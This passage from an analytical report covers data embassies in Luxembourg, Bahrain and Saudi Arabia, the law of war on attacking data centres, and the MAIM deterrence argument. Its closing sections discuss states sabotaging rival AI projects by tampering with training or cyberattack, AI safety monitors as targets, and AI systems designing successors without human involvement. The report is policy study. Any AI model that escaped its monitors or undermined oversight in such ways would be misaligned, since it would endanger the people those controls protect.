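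Bahrain's decree is a domestic law open to foreign customers in general. Its stated purpose is to encourage foreign use of, and investment in, cloud computing in Bahrain, according to *Diplomatic immunity for data*, an article by the Middle Eastern law firm Al Tamimi. The data stays subject to the law of the customer's home state. Andrew Fawcett, a partner at the firm, says in EnterpriseAM's *Can the UAE retain its AI investment darling reputation* that under such schemes, a court in the customer's state issues a final order for access, and a court or similar body in the host country checks it before the data centre complies. Bahrain can amend its law alone, whereas changing the Estonian agreement requires both governments to agree.

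Saudi Arabia published its draft for consultation in April 2025. It proposes three kinds of hub, which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), by another law firm, sets out:

- A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia that gave it immunities like those of diplomats.
- A company would run an extended hub under the law of a foreign state. That state would have to guarantee the company's compliance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.
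- A Saudi-registered company would run a virtual hub, but the law of the customers' home state would govern their content. Courts there could issue binding orders, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations lapsed. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) lists a 120-day transition period for a virtual hub. The agreement with the foreign state would set the period for the other two. Luxembourg has to give Estonia 24 months' notice to end its arrangement. A short period is a serious weakness, because a host is most likely to end an arrangement in a crisis, when the other state most needs its data.

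Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as a proposal, and Nighat still called it a draft in August 2026.

The UAE's plans are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its president and India's prime minister told their officials to explore the possibility of digital embassies, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that the UAE had expressed interest but that the idea was new to India and might need a regulatory framework (LatestLY's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing digital embassies*). Neither country has announced a signed agreement.

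### Ukraine's emergency transfer in 2022

Ukraine moved its data abroad without a data embassy treaty. Its law had barred government data from commercial clouds, and ministries used servers in government buildings. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft later reported that one of Russia's early missile attacks had targeted a government data centre.

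Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian staff copied registers and other records onto them. By June, Amazon said it had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would have taken about three months. Microsoft also moved government systems into its data centres elsewhere in Europe.

The transfer relied on contracts with companies and the ordinary law of the host countries. That was enough because those countries supported Ukraine and had no reason to seize its data, and because the companies provided much of the help for free. A state with fewer allies could not count on friendly hosts or free help. The arrangement also left Ukraine dependent on American companies, which American courts can order to hand over data they hold abroad. Estonia avoids some of this risk by owning its servers.

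Ukraine's experience suggests that having a copy of the data abroad matters far more than a treaty. A treaty takes months or years to negotiate and ratify, while changing domestic law and making a first copy can take weeks. Even weeks may be too long once fighting starts. Amazon's customers in the UAE had less than a day between the failures of the first and second zones.

### What immunity can and cannot stop

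The Estonian agreement is most useful against Luxembourg's own authorities. If a Luxembourg judge ordered the police to copy Estonia's population register, the agreement would make the search unlawful. That protection still depends on Luxembourg honoring the agreement. Estonia could take a breach to arbitration, but if Luxembourg refused to appoint an arbitrator, Estonia would have to wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

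Immunity would not stop a missile. Luxembourg has no fighter jets of its own, and the agreement doesn't require it to protect the site better than the rest of the country. Luxembourg City is roughly 1,600 km from Tallinn, which puts the copy beyond the range of many weapons that could reach Estonia, but not of long-range drones and missiles. Both countries belong to NATO, so they might well be fighting in the same war, and the site would then lose the protection that the law of armed conflict gives to objects in neutral states.

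Immunity also would not protect the site's power supply. The agreement gives the site the same priority as foreign diplomatic missions when communications fail, but has no similar provision for electricity. The site therefore depends on its own backup supply. According to e-Estonia, the data centre is rated Tier 4, the highest level. The emergency clause would also let a Luxembourg fire crew enter and cut the power, as firefighters did at a burning Amazon building in the UAE.

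If an army occupied Luxembourg, it could take the servers, and Estonia would have to rely on encryption to keep the data secret.

The agreement gives Estonia much more help if Estonia itself is occupied. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it can't identify one, it must protect the data and equipment like its own archives until a legal representative appears. If an occupier installed a new government and demanded the population register, Luxembourg could refuse to recognise that government, much as many Western states refused to recognise the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia. An Estonian government in exile could then keep issuing documents and checking who owned what, as long as it still had the keys and some staff who knew the systems.

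### The Gulf as host and as customer

Neither Amazon nor any government has said that embassy-type data was in the Gulf buildings that Iran hit. Some could have been in Bahrain, where a 2018 law invited foreign parties to store data. If a foreign ministry had kept the only copy of its files in Amazon's Bahrain region and lost it, the law would have settled which courts could order access to the files, but it would not have restored them.

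Nighat observes that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain have mostly wanted to host other countries' data rather than protect their own. Their appeal as hosts depended on their claims to political stability and modern infrastructure, and the war has weakened both.

Gulf governments have some reason to become customers as well. Jeff Cooper, a cloud security specialist, told EnterpriseAM that the case for data embassies was stronger than ever, because an attack on domestic infrastructure could leave a government "digitally paralyzed". EnterpriseAM gives the example of the UAE's central bank. A commercial bank with excellent backups still can't move money if the central clearing system is down, so a working copy of that system abroad would protect private business too.

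Gulf governments have so far shown little sign of acting on this. The UAE's talks with India could lead to India hosting Emirati data, but they began before the war. Rest of World's *Are data embassies the future in era of conflicts* quotes two opposing forecasts. Mahmoud Abuwasel, a lawyer, expects the strikes to make data embassies mainstream. Nada Ilhab of the consultancy Access Partnership thinks that for most states the benefits do not yet justify the cost. Ilhab's view fits the evidence better for now, because nobody has announced a new agreement in the nine months since the first strikes. But negotiations are slow and often secret, so this could change quickly.

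### From records to AI

The Emirati company G42, which leads the UAE's AI campus project, has made the most explicit proposal for AI embassies. In January 2026 it launched a "Digital Embassies" framework and an operating model called Greenshield. G42 says these would let a country run AI on infrastructure abroad while keeping full legal authority over its data, systems and policies. The company wants foreign governments to use its data centres, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* reports that the UAE has taken up the idea in talks with other governments.

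According to CMS, the Saudi draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". But the regulator behind it, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, said the extended and virtual hubs were aimed at major AI and cloud companies (CST (2025)).

Estonia's agreement might already cover an AI model that Estonia owns. It protects any "data and information systems" that Estonia stores on its equipment, which is broad enough to include the model's weights. Running the model for Estonian ministries also looks compatible with the agreement's purpose. Renting the machines to a private company to train a commercial model would be much harder to justify.

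To get this protection, a foreign developer would need its government's sponsorship, as in the Saudi extended hub, because the immunity belongs to the state. In a virtual hub, foreign law would cover the content customers stored, which could include models they had adapted. It is less clear whether that law would cover the provider's own weights.

Responsibility for misuse is a harder problem for AI than for records. A stored land register does little harm, but criminals could use a model running in a data embassy to attack a hospital in a third country. Under the terms of Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, Luxembourg's police could not enter the site or block its communications. Luxembourg could object that the use broke international law, go to arbitration, or end the agreement with 24 months' notice. It might also try to rely on the emergency clause, but that clause seems to have been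 written for physical dangers such as fire.

The Saudi draft assigns responsibility more clearly. A foreign government would be responsible for its private hub, while the operator would be responsible for an extended hub and the foreign government would have to make sure the operator complied. In a virtual hub, authorities in the customers' home state would investigate misuse of their content. Saudi authorities could also intervene in emergencies, which would let them stop a dangerous model sooner than Luxembourg could but would weaken the immunity. Any agreement for AI would have to settle who can order a shutdown and how fast the operator must obey.

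Data embassies would also have to operate under American chip controls. G42 gives its American partners continuous information about its American accelerators in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US partnerships* (2026). The UAE could therefore grant a foreign government legal immunity while American partners monitored the chips running that government's models. This monitoring would not necessarily expose the government's data, but it would limit the site's independence.

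Nighat argues that data embassies are weaker than they look because private companies, many of them American, supply the chips, cloud software and support. Even Estonia had help from Microsoft and Dell EMC. This objection is stronger for AI than for records. If a host country evicted a data embassy, a 120-day transition period would be long enough to copy 13 petabytes over a 10-gigabit line, so the state could probably save its records. It could save its model weights too, but it would still need accelerators in another country to run them.

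## When the law of war allows an attack on a data centre

A data embassy's immunities bind its host country but not a wartime enemy. The enemy must still follow the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks on military objectives. A commercial data centre can be either, depending on what it does for an army at the time. The same rules apply to every side, whoever started the war.

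### The two-part test

The definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling all or part of it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

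Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but states accept the definition as customary law, which binds all three. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, explains how the definition works in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, 2026).

Civilian infrastructure can't qualify as a military objective by its nature, because it has no inherent military character. The usual grounds are use, meaning what the building does now, and purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. An attacker who relies on purpose needs evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen. Most servers could run military software, so that capability alone isn't enough.

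A data centre's contribution to military action doesn't have to be large. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs a targeting system contributes even if nearly all its other work is for shops and schools. But a contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the data centre itself has to contribute.

The advantage from an attack has to be military. Damage to the enemy's economy or morale doesn't count, and according to Schmitt, pressure to negotiate doesn't either. An international commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia made this rule less clear by describing effective pressure to end a conflict as an evident military advantage.

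The United States also reads the definition more broadly than most states. Its military manual includes objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war, such as oil facilities whose exports fund the war. Most states and scholars reject this, because almost any business in a country at war helps fund the government. Under the American view, an enemy could argue that an AI campus was a lawful target because of the revenue it earned. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it has a lot to lose if its enemies use that argument.

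### One building at a time

An attacker has to assess each object separately. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, applies this rule to Ukraine's strikes on more than 20 warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelenskyy said the first warehouses hit had supplied drone components. If true, this could make those buildings lawful targets. But he also called the campaign "long-range sanctions". Khachatryan objects that sanctions apply to companies, while the law of targeting applies to individual objects, and these warehouses have only their owner in common.

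If one Amazon data centre served the American military, Iran still couldn't lawfully attack another just because Amazon owned it. Iran has threatened 18 companies by name, but it would need evidence about each site to attack it lawfully.

The rule also applies within a site. If only some tanks at a fuel depot hold military fuel, only those tanks are possible targets. Likewise, if one hall of a large AI campus were used for military work, separate halls would remain civilian. A shared electrical substation is harder to classify, because it would support the military hall even if it mostly powered the others.

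On the majority view, an entire building becomes a military objective once any part of it meets the test. Schmitt and a minority of others think the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* separately assesses a data centre's building and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. These distinctions are hard to apply to a missile strike, which can start a fire that spreads through the whole building.

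### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to limit that harm, including checking the target and considering other weapons, tactics and times.

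States disagree about how to count the civilian parts of a dual-use building, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Suppose a hall has 200 AI racks and an army uses 10 of them. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the other 190 as civilian harm, because they treat the whole building as the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count it. At about $3 million a rack, the disputed racks are worth about $570 million. All three would count harm to people inside and to nearby civilian buildings.

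Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, concluding that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations. Under the manual, damaging an entire, mostly civilian data centre to reach a few military servers would be unlawful if a more focused cyber weapon could achieve the same result. They doubt bombs could be precise enough unless the military servers were in separate buildings.

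Their reasoning is strongest when the attacker can disable the military servers by hacking. An attacker without that ability might have no narrower option, and destroying a system that was directing strikes could offer a large military advantage. The attack would still have to be proportionate, but a general prohibition covering this case is hard to justify.

### What is known about military use of commercial clouds

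Some work under the Pentagon's shared cloud contract runs on separate equipment. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft and Oracle have facilities in the United States reserved for the Pentagon and that Amazon offers similar regions. Google says the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary public cloud and networks isolated from the internet. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre supporting the contract would be targetable.

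Other armed forces use commercial clouds. Moffet and Travers describe a NATO contract with Google and work by Microsoft and Amazon on a British military network to connect soldiers, commanders and weapons. Amazon and Google also serve Israel's government, including its defence ministry.

*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped the American military find and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. The systems reportedly included Claude. Nobody has shown publicly that any of this work ran in the Gulf data centres that Iran attacked.

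American rules generally keep sensitive military data out of such buildings. It is somewhat more plausible that the military would run AI models in a nearby data centre, because long-distance connections add delay. That is a reason to investigate a site, but it doesn't show what the site was used for. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, told The Intercept that even a data centre's provider can find it hard to determine what services are inside.

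### The Gulf strikes

In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt assess the first strikes. They point out that an attacker must decide whether an object is military before attacking it. Iran said it aimed to find out what the buildings did, which would reverse that order.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Some uncertainty is unavoidable in war, and how much the law tolerates depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings were not doing military work and were not almost certain to do so. They think too little information is public for a definitive judgement. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes.

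The strikes appear illegal on the public record, because Iran gave no evidence of what the buildings were used for. It is harder to conclude that individuals committed a war crime, because that requires evidence of what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended.

Iran later presented its attacks in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations and for American strikes. The law recognises reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. But a state must first demand that the violations stop, exhaust other means and give a warning, and it may direct the reprisal only at the state responsible. Just Security's July article says Iran can't attack Kuwait in reprisal for American violations, and the same reasoning applies to Bahrain. Iran's best legal argument is therefore its claim that Amazon served American military intelligence, but Iran would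 have to support that claim for each building.

The same test applies to the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran. Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge them. If one of the buildings belonged to a bank, most experts would say its financial importance alone did not make it a lawful target.

### Whether backups reduce the military advantage

A military computing service may survive the loss of one data centre by moving to another. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that attacking the first still offers a definite advantage, but a small one if the data is easy to recover. The building would therefore remain a military objective, but the backup would make it harder to justify much civilian harm.

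The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) says that an attacker must assess military advantage without regard to any backup. The two positions give the same answer on whether the building is a military objective. They would conflict only if the attacker also ignored backups when judging proportionality, which would exaggerate what the attack could achieve.

Klonowska and Schmitt's approach is more persuasive. If a building with a backup no longer counted as a military objective, an army could make every site immune from attack by adding a spare. But backups should still affect proportionality, because otherwise an attacker could justify heavy civilian losses for an interruption of a few seconds. Civilian services may have backups too, so the attacker should also consider how many of them would keep running.

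The balance between military advantage and civilian harm changes as sites fail. If a military system had been running across Amazon's three UAE zones, losing one zone might have had little effect, but losing a second could have stopped it. The second attack would have offered a much larger military advantage, but it would also have done more harm to civilians who had moved their services there.

### Russia's and Ukraine's justifications

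Russia claimed that the Ukrainian data centres it attacked handled military intelligence. If true, that military use could justify an attack. But the data centres belonged to at least eight companies, and a general claim about all of them isn't evidence that each building was used this way. Russia's defence ministry also mentioned a "digital detox", but disruption for internet users is not a military advantage.

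Ukraine described its strikes on Yandex as retaliation. Retaliation can't justify them, because Article 52(1) of the protocol, which binds both countries, bars reprisals against civilian objects. The strikes could be lawful only if the buildings were military objectives, whatever Russia had done in Kyiv.

Milanovic and Schmitt examined both countries' justifications in October. Koleda (2026, in Russian) reports in *Ukrainian Forces Violate International Law by Striking Russia's Data Centres* that they wrote that Ukraine's strikes may conflict with the law because Ukraine had not shown that the sites had a military use. ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, published this account and changed "may conflict" to "violate" in the headline. The account is a poor guide to how Milanovic and Schmitt judged the two sides overall.

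The lack of public proof doesn't show that either country's attacks were unlawful. Their legality depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and governments often keep such information secret. But outsiders have no good reason to accept the attacks as lawful without seeing that information.

Some of the Russian sites had possible military connections. If Ukraine was aiming at the machine-tool factory that shares the Sasovo site, it had to count the expected damage to the data centre as civilian harm. If it was aiming at the data centre, the factory mattered only if the data centre served it in some military role. At Balakovo, where Sberbank's site may still have been under construction, Ukraine would have needed reliable evidence of planned military use.

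Russia's new rule reserving 10% of data-centre capacity for the state could make future cases harder to judge. Hosting government websites does not contribute to military action, so the reservation alone would not make a data centre a lawful target. If the armed forces began using that capacity, data centres across the country could become dual-use.

### Lost data and indirect harm

Servers are clearly objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on them counts as an object too. The protocol defines civilian objects only as those that aren't military objectives, which doesn't settle the question. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, doesn't define the term either. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* examines the question using hypothetical cyber operations that delete military data, essential civilian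 records and propaganda.

Whether data is legally an object affects what an attacker must weigh before a missile strike. Amazon and Yandex customers permanently lost data. If data is an object, the attacker must weigh the expected loss of civilian files as well as damage to the machines. Otherwise, destroying a company's only copy of its records might not count.

Treating data as an object could also expose some data centres to attack. Model weights used in a weapon might then be a military objective in their own right, and an enemy might bomb a data centre to destroy them. The attack would achieve little if copies of the weights existed elsewhere.

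An attacker must also consider foreseeable indirect harm. Patient deaths caused by a strike that cuts off a hospital's records count if the attacker could reasonably have expected them. Inconvenience doesn't count. The outage at Yandex affected taxi apps, the loss of which would normally be an inconvenience, but it also affected glucose monitors, whose failure could cause serious injury.

The law is less clear when a service such as banking stops without causing physical harm. Klonowska and Schmitt would count a loss of banking only if it led to something like severe hunger. Moffet and Travers emphasise wider effects, including the loss of communications that aid agencies need. As more hospitals and water companies rely on cloud services, attackers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such harm. Still, they may not know which services run in a particular building,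 because operators keep that information secret for security.

### Staff and neutral hosts

Civilians who work in a data centre keep their protection from attack even if the building becomes a lawful target. They lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting. UNIDIR leaves open whether helping to run a dual-use data centre could qualify. Replacing a cooling pump seems too remote from combat to count, while adjusting a targeting system during an attack is much closer. Staff who keep their protection may still die in a lawful strike on the building, but the attacker has to include them in the proportionality assessment.

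The servers may also be in a country that has stayed out of the war. Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025. A data centre storing such data might meet the two-part test. But bombing it would be a use of force against the Netherlands, and the United Nations Charter allows force against another country only in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation.

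Under the law of neutrality, a neutral state generally must not let its territory become a base for one side's military operations. But a 1907 Hague convention allows it to leave telephone and telegraph lines open to both sides. Cloud storage resembles those lines in some ways, while running a targeting model looks more like hosting part of a military headquarters. Some lawyers think a state at war may act on neutral territory if the neutral government cannot or will not stop serious misuse by the enemy. That exception is disputed, and an attack that relied on it could bring another country into the war.

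Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an armed conflict with both countries, even if Iran had previously been fighting only the United States and Israel. A country that hosts another state's military computing can't assume that neutrality will protect it.

### AI training and safety monitoring

A data centre is not a military objective merely because it has trained a powerful model. Klonowska and Schmitt say this is true even if an army now uses the model. The table applies the general test to several kinds of AI work during an armed conflict.

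| What the site does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Runs a model that an army is using in operations | Military objective if disabling the site would hinder the operations |
| Adapts a model for an army's current operations | Probably a military objective |
| Previously trained a model that an army now uses | Civilian |
| Trains a general commercial model with no planned military use | Civilian |
| Monitors only civilian AI systems | Civilian |
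| Runs monitoring that a military AI system needs in order to work | Possibly a military objective |

The Intercept raised the case of Amazon's data centre in Indiana, which has been used in training Claude. Kalpouzos said that ongoing training of a model used in military operations, such as improving how it classifies objects, could make such a site a lawful target.

The hardest case is a data centre training a general model that the armed forces will probably buy, along with millions of other customers. An enemy might argue that the site is making military software. But the model could be more like the electronics in a warehouse of the online retailer Wildberries, which don't become military supplies just because a soldier might order them. A contract for military use of the next model would strengthen the enemy's argument. The enemy would still have to show that stopping the training would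 bring a concrete military advantage, which is harder when the army can keep using the current model. Fear that a rival might someday build an overwhelmingly powerful AI would not meet that requirement.

Destroying a military model's safety monitor could offer a military advantage if the model stops whenever the monitor is offline. If the model keeps running, the attack may remove restraints on it without hindering the army, and the legal case for the attack would be much weaker.

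The protocol gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and to things civilians need to survive, such as drinking water. It has no similar rule for AI monitoring. Deaths caused by an unmonitored model could count as indirect harm, but only if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen them.

### Separating military and civilian computing

Governments must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three ways to do this with computing:

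- keep military work out of data centres that serve civilians
- use commercial providers, but put military systems in physically separate buildings or modules
- where sharing is unavoidable, avoid sharing with critical services such as health and banking.

South Korea has chosen a separate military data centre. North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But a single military hub is a clear and lawful target, so the army needs a protected backup. Israel argues that government facilities alone can't match the chips and storage that large cloud companies provide.

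Physically separate commercial modules, which Amazon already offers the Pentagon, would avoid some of that problem. If military work took 2% of a 1-gigawatt campus, a separate 20-megawatt building would cost about $600 million at the UAE's price. Most of that would not be extra spending, because the army would need the chips anyway. But it would have to spend more on spare machines, because it could no longer borrow idle ones from civilian customers.

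Software barriers are cheaper but do little to protect a data centre from bombing. Lawfare, an American legal publication, notes that access controls can keep military and civilian data apart, but both still depend on the same hardware. An enemy could argue that this shared hardware contributes to military action.

Moffet and Travers say states have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. UNIDIR treats this as unsettled, because the law requires only feasible precautions. Separation is easier to arrange before a building opens. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) links peacetime decisions about location and protection to the risks civilians face in war. A wealthy government that signs a long contract for military AI will find it hard to argue that a separate building was not feasible.

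Separation works only if the enemy believes it and wants to obey the law. A government could tell an enemy, perhaps through the ICRC, which buildings have no military role. It might hesitate, because the list would help the enemy infer where the military systems were. In *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, Rough (2025) calls for governments to treat data centres as strategic assets. That might bring more money for protection, but it could also make an enemy less willing to believe that a commercial site is civilian.

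### Marking protected sites

Another proposal is to mark protected digital infrastructure, as a red cross marks a hospital. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to identify the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations. Hackers who wanted to obey the law could use software to check for the emblem before a cyber operation and leave those systems alone.

A digital emblem would offer much less protection against missiles, since a drone operator can't see which server belongs to a hospital. A mark on the building would be visible, but it would be misleading if an army also used the servers inside. Someone would have to inspect the site and withdraw the mark if the site's use changed, but cloud work can move between buildings within minutes.

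Marking could also show an attacker who wants to hurt civilians where the most important services are. It could give customers a false sense of safety, and they might then neglect their backups. A mark would be most credible on a building used only for hospital records or other protected work, with inspectors accepted by both sides. Most commercial data centres have too many customers, and disclose too little about them, to meet that standard.

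## Deterrence and the case for leaving AI sites vulnerable

The law of war doesn't let a state bomb a data centre just because it fears what a rival might build there. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) still expect states to sabotage AI projects they fear, and think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If they are right, some ways of protecting an AI site could provoke an attack on it.

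### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be able to dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI, so they would want to stop the project either way.
3. They have the means to stop it. They can spy on it, secretly tamper with training, launch open cyberattacks, or physically attack data centres and power plants. Beyond that, they can threaten things unrelated to AI.
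4. A state that expects this response can't count on winning a race to dominance, so it has less reason to start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues say physical attack is probably unnecessary because cheaper, quieter methods should work. They say they are not calling for attacks. They present MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as something governments could make more stable.

A simple model shows when the threat of sabotage would work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns illustrative payoffs to two states deciding whether to race. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves a lone racer with 0. The expected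 payoff from racing alone is then 4(1 − s), which is less than 3 if s is above 25%. But if a government valued dominance at 12 instead of 4, sabotage would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to deter it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a case in which the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25%. It would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower.

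### Why a bunker could provoke an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think fully protecting AI sites would be expensive and slow, so a state that tried it would risk falling behind. They also think such protection would be destabilising, and compare it to missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. One reason was that a country confident of blocking retaliation might strike first, and its enemy might attack before the defences were ready.

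An AI bunker could create the same pressure. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival became dominant and 30 if it attacked the rival's project. An attack has an 80% chance of success at the present site but only 20% once the project moves underground. If the site stays exposed, the state can wait until it is sure the project is a bid for dominance, because an attack would then still prevent an expected loss of 80. If the bunker is nearly finished, the state must decide now, because an attack after the move would prevent an expected loss of only 20, less than the 30 it would lose by attacking. Attacking now is worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that the project is a bid for dominance.

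Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that hardening can reveal a state's intentions. They say that if a state keeps fortifying its project while refusing inspections and negotiations, even after milder sabotage, its rivals will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent.

The case for leaving AI sites vulnerable was easier to make before 2026. The UAE has an obvious reason to want interceptors and thick walls around its AI campus, and so does any company that saw what happened to Amazon. Those measures do little against a superpower's hackers or its heavier missiles. The stability argument therefore applies mainly to deep bunkers, strong missile defences and extreme secrecy around the most advanced projects, and it gives a bank or hospital no reason to leave its servers exposed.

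Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to find ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

Delaney adds that a supporter of MAIM should not seek SL5, the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into a project and disrupt it without bombing it. This conflicts with protecting model weights from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who might obtain a model that a foreign spy had stolen. SL4 might be a compromise, since it should keep out criminals but not a superpower's best spies.

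### Seeing a rival's progress and agreeing on a limit

A state can't threaten a project effectively if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are fairly easy to watch but may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data also matter, and satellites can't photograph them. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

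Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to dominance. If spies would detect this 90% of the time, but also raise an alarm 10% of the time when the rival was not close, about two-thirds of alarms would be false. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not close to dominance.

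Spying can also make matters worse. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by giving states a reason to accept inspections. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. To get inspections, a state would have to threaten sabotage over a limit it couldn't monitor without them. MIRI says a state could break the circle only by threatening other targets, which would be closer to blackmail.

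States would also need to know roughly where the limit was. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. MIRI objects that this limit is about as late as a state could react, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursion may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

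Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But vague limits are riskier for AI, because a government that would easily recognise a blackout might not recognise the week a rival's research became fully automated.

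### Stopping a project or only delaying it

MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project down. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice a problem and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI, and both carried on more slowly. The exercises are a small sample, and their players may behave differently from governments.

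RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that physical attacks could stop a rival's AI project either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress instead that few things need to fail to stop a leading project, since it depends on enormous data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security.

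Both could be right, because stopping a single training run is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry. An attacker might halt the run by disabling one campus, but the developer could then use computers elsewhere that had been serving customers.

A delay could still matter. Delaney points out that the gap between the two countries matters, rather than which of them first crosses some line. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, it loses its lead. The follower would have to repeat the attack whenever the gap reopened, and the leader would probably sabotage the follower's projects in return. MAIM could therefore plausibly keep the leader from getting far ahead of its rival, but it would do less to stop two countries that were advancing together.

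In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one.

### Copies, dispersal and cheaper training

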